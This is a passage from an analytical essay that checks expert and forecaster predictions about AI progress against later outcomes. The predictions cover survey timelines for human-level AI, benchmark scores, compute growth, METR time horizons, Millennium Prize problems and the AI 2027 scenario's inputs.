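The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, at 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 in both earlier waves. The two dates should be close together, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. In 2023, the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 20% chance by 2051. That difference of 30 percentage points is nearly twice the largest change between any two waves.

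Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL dates differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption when answering the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question. Before the FAOL question, they estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about a surgeon's work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have associated occupations with physical work, or estimated when employers would replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

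New evidence is therefore the best explanation for the change, though the dates themselves remain very uncertain. The survey can't show which evidence moved people, or whether some of them were reacting to news coverage of AI. Its shorter-term milestones moved only one year earlier on average. Forecasters who publish their reasoning are easier to judge. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They attribute the change to METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In August, the team member with the earliest dates had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the survey waves predate this evidence.

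### Asking the same people again

Researchers can rule out a change in the pool of respondents by surveying the same people again. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of 296 researchers that included respondents from the first AI Impacts wave. But they changed the definition of human-level AI from every task to almost all economically relevant tasks, which makes the dates hard to compare with those from 2016.

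*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, which answers a new survey every month. The experts are computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of its survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Respondents answered on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and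 superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

This tests coherence better than the AI Impacts waves do, because the people, the question and the target year all stayed the same. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Coherent forecasters might show a small net rise like this after nine months of slightly surprising news. But the test measures expected impact, so it can't show whether the same people would have moved their dates for human-level AI.

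The same wave included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

LEAP's 2050 date for AGI and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 date for HLMI describe different events, so comparing them doesn't show that experts have hardly changed their minds since 2023 or have become slightly more cautious. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a strong professional, at the 90th percentile, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. HLMI has to beat human workers at everything, including plumbing and surgery. LEAP's system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labor, while HLMI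 has to be cheaper. On all these points AGI is the easier target and should come first. AGI is harder in one respect, because it has to be on sale, while HLMI only has to be feasible. A footnote to the institute's results also defines AGI differently, as better than "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The condition also matters, because the median of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees by 2100. With an 80% chance that it does, the overall chance is 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065. Linear interpolation puts the unconditional 50% year at about 2057. This is approximate, because it combines the median answers to two separate questions and no single expert need hold both views. The HLMI date has no such condition, and respondents who thought HLMI would never happen lowered the average.

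Finally, LEAP's AGI question is about what the panelists will say. They may take years to agree that a system qualifies, or may agree too soon, so a forecaster has to predict both the technology and her colleagues' judgment of it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticizes an earlier question of this kind, in which experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the fastest scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. But a forecaster would have given the same answer if she were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario and that they would be wrong. The institute has since corrected the wording of its report. The AGI question is better in this respect because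 the experts gave the probability of a definite event, that a majority of the panel would agree that a system qualifies.

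## Have experts' dated milestones been tested by events?

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot be checked yet, but many of the dates and probabilities forecasters gave for nearer milestones can. The largest set comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants underestimated the cost of training runs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the 38 outcomes known by 2025.

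Four of the outcomes concern what AI systems can do. Three are the best scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is AI systems' gold-medal performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students. The table lists the probability that each group gave to what happened.

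| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

### From a probability to a range

These are probabilities of single outcomes, but they also show roughly where each outcome fell in a forecaster's range. If a forecaster gave a 7.2% chance of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached, that score is at the 92.8th percentile of her forecast, which is outside her 80% range but inside her 90% range.

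Read this way, the superforecasters' 80% ranges missed the results on MATH and MMLU but included the one on QuALITY. Their 90% ranges missed only the Olympiad gold. The domain experts' 80% ranges included all three test scores but missed the Olympiad gold, which their 90% range included. Whether an outcome counts as a miss therefore depends partly on the width of the range. The percentages describe groups, and individual forecasters' ranges varied.

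One miss doesn't show that a forecast was careless. A forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of many unrelated events should expect about one in 43 of them to happen. To show that her probabilities were too low, we would need many such events, and they would have to happen more often than she predicted. The four AI outcomes are weaker evidence than four unrelated ones, because faster progress in AI makes all of them more likely.

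A single outcome is more useful for comparing two forecasters. The domain experts gave the Olympiad gold a probability 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. A reader who had considered the two groups' views of AI equally plausible should now favor the experts' view by 3.7 to 1, or 79% to 21%. This compares only those two views, and a forecaster who had given the gold medal an even chance would have done better than both groups on this question.

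A low probability also doesn't show what was wrong with a range. The superforecasters may have had the right median but too narrow a range, or a reasonably wide range around a median that was too low. Both they and the domain experts were too optimistic about two climate technologies in the tournament, which makes it less likely that participants underestimated technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

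Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected more progress than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups did about equally well overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to the 3rd percentile.

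Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. AI test scores fit neither description, so the result doesn't support assuming that AI will stay as it is. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

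Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had no consistent relation to their estimates of existential risk. The next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### The AI Impacts task list

AI Impacts, whose surveys supply the best-known dates for HLMI, also asks researchers when AI will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks and received about 250 answers on each. Grace and colleagues count a task as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because perhaps nobody has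 tried.

The 2016 forecasts looked good at first. Levermore (2023) judged that the experts had expected nine of the milestones by March 2023, and that ten had happened. He also calculated the experts' Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a milestone that happened, 0 for one that didn't). They scored 0.21; lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score would have been 0.26 if they had expected everything 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner.

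The experts had the overall pace about right. But 0.21 is not much better than 0.25, so they either gave probabilities near the middle or were often wrong about which tasks would come first. Scott Alexander was more impressed. He opens *Through a Glass Darkly* by saying that nobody predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts who were asked to.

The 2022 survey makes the success of the 2016 forecasts look less like skill. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* pointed out that the 2022 respondents put several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT managed within months, along with at least one that AI had clearly mastered before the survey came out. The commenter concluded that the 2016 group had probably been lucky. ChatGPT was one of the reasons the 2016 forecasts scored well, so calling the end of 2022 unpredictable does not excuse the later group's misses.

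Part of the problem is the survey's format. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A researcher who thinks AI can already do a task might answer 95%, 99% and 100%, but so might one who expects it in four years. The fitted curve is the same for both and puts the 50% date some way into the future. The comment is still right about respondents who answered with a large number of years.

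The format also complicates comparisons between waves. Grace and colleagues report that of 18 tasks dated in 2016, later respondents gave an earlier date for three and a later date for 15. A later date doesn't necessarily mean the 2016 forecast was too early, because respondents in 2023 couldn't give a date before 2023. Any task that the 2016 group had correctly dated to 2021 would therefore count as having moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, when this effect was small, 21 of 32 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later.

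AI clearly achieved some of the tasks before their forecast dates. In 2016, the respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that AI would translate as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024 and write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could do both by 2023, no more than a few years ahead of those dates.

The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do each of two tasks by 2028 without further human help. The tasks were fine-tuning an open language model and building a website that takes payments. By the end of 2025 AI systems had exceeded the human reference score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning a language model, though the conditions differ somewhat because the survey task starts from a one-sentence description. By late 2026 the best models could complete software tasks much longer than building a payment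 site. Both results therefore came up to three years before the latest date consistent with the forecast. The survey paper charts a range from 25% to 75% probability for each task, and these results are too close to the 50% dates to discredit those ranges.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Academic researchers might be slow to notice progress in AI companies, so comparing their forecasts with those of people who follow the companies closely is useful. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that the AI Digest website ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. The 421 respondents forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

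The table combines the medians and outcomes from Epoch AI's review of the survey. Respondents could also give an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of these ranges included the outcome.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human reference) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
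| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across the seven questions, 702 of 906 ranges (about 77%) included the outcome, close to the 80% the respondents were aiming for. This is a good result in such a fast-moving field. But there were only seven outcomes, so the 906 ranges are far from independent tests. The ranges also did worse than average on the revenue question, where more than two-fifths missed the outcome. Only 111 people gave a valid range for that question, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

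Some of the medians were close partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 24%. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Combining the two groups produced the nearly perfect median of 40%. OpenAI had measured o3's score itself, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome, put o3 at no more than 18.7%.

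Respondents' forecast for Cybench was too low, partly because the survey gave them an outdated best score of 35%. Its organizers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Some respondents also expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training specifically for the test and that scores usually rise quickly to their ceiling. This reasoning was sound, but it led to a forecast seven points too high.

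The outcomes are also inexact. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecast and the result refer to somewhat different tests. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld result of 66.3%, which would have made the forecast's error about six points instead of 12.

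The revenue forecast had the largest error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4x from the figure respondents saw. The same growth from the year-end figure would give about $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated figure explains about half of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8x in a year. A low starting point also caused much of the error in the tournament's forecasts of training costs.

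The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and 65% for model autonomy, and both rose. The equivalent forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was 30%. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues thought this question would go unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, judging that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard for helping people with basic training create such a threat. That outcome depends on how one translates the new rating into the old one, and an event given a 30% chance is not very surprising anyway.

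Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 or earlier were slightly worse than the others at forecasting the coming year's results on the technical tests, though the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI adds that people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests matter.

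### Time horizons in 2026

In the spring wave of the expert panel LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the growth the experts had expected by December had already happened. Their median forecast, a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, implies doubling about every seven months. That matches the older long-run trend METR estimated in 2025, but it starts from a record that was about to be broken.

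*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's estimates on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is probably the horizon at 50% success, METR's usual headline measure, so it can't be compared directly with the 80% horizon of 3.4 hours. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate after May, it would have reached about 11 hours by the date of the update.

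The median for the end of 2026 was almost certainly too low, probably by a factor of about three. This isn't strictly a miss, because a median alone sets no upper limit. An 11-hour horizon would also exceed a longer-term milestone from the same survey, an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of reaching that milestone by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts' two medians imply that doublings would slow to about one every three years after 2026. If the rough calculation for November is right, the horizon reached eight hours in 2026.

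Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such horizons are weak evidence about real work. He compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This criticism doesn't excuse the LEAP forecast's error, because the forecast was about METR's measure. But it matters to modelers who use the horizon to predict the automation of research, because the horizon could exceed its forecast while AI's progress on the real work it is meant to represent lagged behind.

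LEAP's experts were too cautious about programming contests as well. Their median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a changing collection of contest problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems after the survey closed. Later sets may be harder, but the institute counts the best result on any set, so the final figure cannot be lower than 33%.

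### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 277 LEAP experts in August and September 2025. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2040 ranged from 30% to 81%.

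In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had confirmed it.

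The experts' answers, treated as a forecast of when AI would do the mathematics, put the 10th percentile at 2027. The first solution came in 2026, before a typical expert's 80% range began. The miss is modest, since an outcome should fall below a forecast's 10th percentile one time in ten.

The experts answered a stricter question, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. A solution would therefore have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland put the probability of a yes at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

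The 10% forecast for 2027 was too low as the probability that the problem would be solved, but too high as the probability that the question would officially resolve yes. It will probably still score well, because the official answer will almost certainly be no. A yes by 2030 is also uncertain. The two-year wait for a solution published in late 2026 would end in late 2028, but the Clay Institute took more than seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The Riemann proof may take longer to publish in a suitable form. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages.

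The experts' written reasons are easier to judge than their percentages. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified it as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and his date was only slightly too early, although another company solved it first. Skeptics cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. They also argued that only one problem had been solved in 25 years, but the record of human mathematicians turned out to be a poor guide to what machines could do. Their other argument was that language models couldn't produce the new concepts a solution would need. It is hard to say whether the Riemann proof contains one,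 since nobody has been able to read it as an ordinary argument.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey included a similar task, in which an AI is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as these and must solve one "without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues' chart, which runs from the earliest milestones to the latest, places this task just after HLMI, so its 50% date was no earlier than 2047. The ordering makes some sense, because HLMI only has to match human workers, and no human had solved the problems. But the 2026 results came about two decades before 2047. The Riemann proof may not meet the condition about human input, because Alpöge took part in the work, but probably few of the survey's respondents expected AI to come so close by 2026.

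*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, sets an even stricter condition, requiring an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A group of 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 and an upper quartile of August 2045. Their lower quartile was before 2030, but the question's scale begins in 2030 and groups all earlier dates together, with a combined probability of 26.5%. If a qualifying proof appears in 2027, readers won't be able to tell from this forecast whether the date was slightly or very surprising.

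## Which inputs came in slower than forecast?

Some inputs grew more slowly than forecast, although in most of the errors described so far, budgets grew and algorithms and test scores improved faster than forecasters expected. Cotra's $1 billion training run for 2025 would have cost about twice as much as the largest known one. Extending a trend that OpenAI published in 2018 would have overestimated training compute by far more. The AI 2027 scenario also forecast faster progress than occurred on several of the measures its authors later checked.

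### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. The researchers chose well-known systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it.

Where possible, the researchers counted operations. AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and each step is two operations. Training takes three times as many operations as a forward pass because it also runs the network backward. Multiplying by 1.2 million images and 90 passes gives about 5×10^17 operations. Where a paper lacked these details, they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and a utilization rate, usually a third. For AlexNet, this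 also gives about 5×10^17.

"AI and Compute" aimed to get each compute figure right to within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough because compute had grown 300,000-fold. If the first and last figures were each wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the doubling time would still be between about 2.9 and 4.1 months. The choice of systems and the end date of the series mattered more.

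OpenAI gave no range for future growth and warned that a past trend can't show how long growth will last, but it saw a case for several more years at this rate. It noted that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". At constant prices, growth of 11.5x a year would raise the hardware cost of the largest run from $5 million to $1 trillion in about five years. Two months later, Carey (2018) extended a 3.5-month doubling time into the future in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and asked how long it could last. As late as 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used the 3.4-month doubling time to project training costs and study what might limit them.

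AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, remained the largest known training run until August 2021, and the largest model of October 2021 used only about four times as much compute. Four years of growth at the 2018 rate would have brought 14 doublings, or about an 18,000-fold increase.

Larger datasets later showed slower growth. For 93 systems from September 2012 to February 2022, the doubling time was 5.7 months, with an interval of 4.9 to 6.8. The 31 systems from before 2018 had a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI had described its own period well. The 62 later systems had a doubling time of 4.5 months. The whole period has a longer doubling time than either part because the fitted line for the later systems starts about 20 times lower than the line for the earlier ones ends.

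The researchers who assembled the larger dataset preferred the explanation that a few companies began training exceptionally large systems in late 2015, while compute for ordinary systems kept growing at its old rate. The alternative is that a single trend slowed down. OpenAI's trend line started with ordinary systems and ended with DeepMind's exceptionally large Go programs, so it was steeper than the long-run trend for either group. One of those programs, AlphaGo Master, used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system. Compute for the exceptionally large systems doubled every 3.0 months up to the end of 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards.

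The record for training compute has grown at roughly the slower pace. It doubled about every 8.7 months between AlphaGo Zero, which used 3×10^23 operations, and Grok 4, which used an estimated 5×10^26 in mid-2025. Growth at the 2018 rate would have produced a run 100,000 times larger than Grok 4's by then.

This was not strictly a miss, because OpenAI gave only a past average with no range. A range could have been estimated from the same years. The 31 early systems in the larger dataset give 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes the 5.2-month doubling time implied by Epoch AI's current estimate of 5x a year, but not the 8.7-month doubling time of the record itself.

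### The ranges behind AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, gives one value for each quantity at each date. The timelines model behind it used distributions, most of which Lifland and Jurkovic gave as 80% intervals. The table lists the main distributions. Lifland and Jurkovic did not state a probability for the ranges of 3% to 30% and 5% to 60%.

| Input | Range given in April 2025 | Evidence since |
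|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 2.5 to 9 months | About 4.3 months |
| Date of RE-Bench saturation (score of 1.5) | Lifland: September 2025 to January 2031; Jurkovic: August 2025 to November 1, 2026 | Best score 1.13 at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at saturation | Lifland: 0.5 to 15 hours; Jurkovic: 0.5 to 12 hours | About 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 0.25 to 6 months | 1.4 months in one case |
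| Speedup of algorithmic progress from the AI tools of 2022–2024 | 3% to 30% | No direct measurement |
| Further speedup at saturation, compared with 2024 | 5% to 60% | Very uncertain, possibly above 60% |
| Time to make a superhuman coder 30x faster and cheaper | 0.5 to 30 months | None until such a system exists |
| Speedup of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | Lifland: 2.5x to 40x; Jurkovic: 2x to 20x | None until such a system exists |

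The doubling time has the best evidence. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated it with a larger set of tasks. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for growth since 2023 and stayed at about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. All these estimates fall well inside Lifland and Jurkovic's range of about 76 to 274 days.

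Those trends include years before the forecast, so growth since then is a better test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is 3.6 doublings in about 13 and a half months, or one every 3.7 months. At the forecasters' median of 4.5 months per doubling, the same growth would have taken more than 16 months. They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case the growth would have taken about 14 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task set between the two measurements, but growth was at least as fast as the median forecast.

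RE-Bench is harder to judge. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on five of its machine-learning problems, roughly what the best human could do in eight hours per problem. The best score rose from about 0.6 in early 2025 to 1.13 by the end of the year. At that rate it would have reached 1.5 around the middle of 2026, inside both forecasters' ranges. If saturation came after November 1, 2026, it was later than Jurkovic's range but not Lifland's. A high score alone doesn't establish the date of saturation, because the system also can't spend more on compute than a person would earn for the same work.

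Mythos Preview provides one check on the forecast for the lead of internal models. Anthropic began using it internally on February 24, 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. The forecasters' median was 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

None of these inputs has clearly come in slower than its stated range. The finding that AI progress lagged behind AI 2027 is based on the scenario, which gives a single value for each quantity rather than a range.

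### How the authors graded the scenario

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each comparison as a pace, where 1x means on schedule and 0.5x means half as fast. Overall, progress on the quantitative predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
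|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

One of the largest shortfalls was on SWE-bench Verified, a software test. The best score was 72% when the forecast began and rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated progress on this test. Revenue was the main exception to the slow pace, and its growth has accelerated since. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualized 8x in early 2026.

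Growth in total compute was mostly on schedule, but the largest single training run was probably behind. The authors' best guess was that no leading company had completed a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They stressed that they were very uncertain because companies disclose so little.

The 65% figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about compute, so the authors first grouped the predictions into categories, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower result because they were more uncertain about what a given amount of compute would achieve than about how much compute there would be.

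A pace below 1x doesn't show that a forecaster's range was wrong. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. That matches Jurkovic's own April 2025 median of 2028 and is earlier than Lifland's, which was 2030. The pace may not stay constant, though. The authors expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the scenario's later stages further unless AI speeds up research enough to compensate.

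By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may come from a change in what it counted. It dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which removed the poor SWE-bench result. It also left out the Chinese company's compute budget for lack of data. The scenario's largest error was now its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion, since the survey chosen to measure this showed no change.

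Uplift brought the overall pace down because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. As an invented example, suppose they had thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 1.6 times as fast a year later, but they now think the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. Uplift would have risen by 0.2, two-thirds of the forecast increase, but only to the scenario's starting point, so its pace measured from the original start would be zero. The authors note that "pace" is not a natural way to describe the error in this situation.

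### Two baselines for one time horizon

In the grading, whether METR's 80% time horizon grew more slowly than forecast depends on which forecast is used. At the end of 2025, the horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the April 2025 model, among those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the authors originally published in a graph.

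An outside critic pointed out that that curve didn't represent the model's simulations well, and the authors agreed. The published curve had run about 1.6 times as fast as the central trajectory up to that point (1.04 divided by 0.66). AI therefore looks a third behind schedule when compared with the published graph, but the same measurement puts it slightly ahead of what the model actually predicted.

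The forecast doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, and observed growth was close to the middle of that range. The central trajectory is better for testing the model, and the published curve for testing what readers were told, but neither tests the doubling time used as an input.

A year later, progress compares less favorably with the central trajectory, which has an 80% horizon of about three work weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview put the best models' 80% horizon at about 11 hours in November 2026. A second estimate is about eight hours, because the 50% horizon had probably reached one work week (40 hours) by then, and the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon in METR's 2025 data. Either way, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the trajectory's figure, between three and four doublings short. These estimates are rough because METR has published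 no horizon for the newest models, and Kinniment and colleagues say capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The trajectory pulled ahead because its doublings get shorter over time. Steady growth at 3.7 months per doubling is faster than the model's median input, but it still falls behind a curve that keeps accelerating. The shortfall therefore comes from the trajectory's assumed acceleration, not from its starting rate.

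### What trials and surveys found about uplift

Jurkovic had little direct evidence for his guess that the AI tools of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Even a precise measurement of programmers' productivity would not show how much the tools sped up algorithmic progress, because researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that a 50% gain in productivity might speed it up by only 15%.

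The first careful measurement of programmers came out three months after AI 2027. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on large, mature software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Most developers who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is

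*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value is a speedup.

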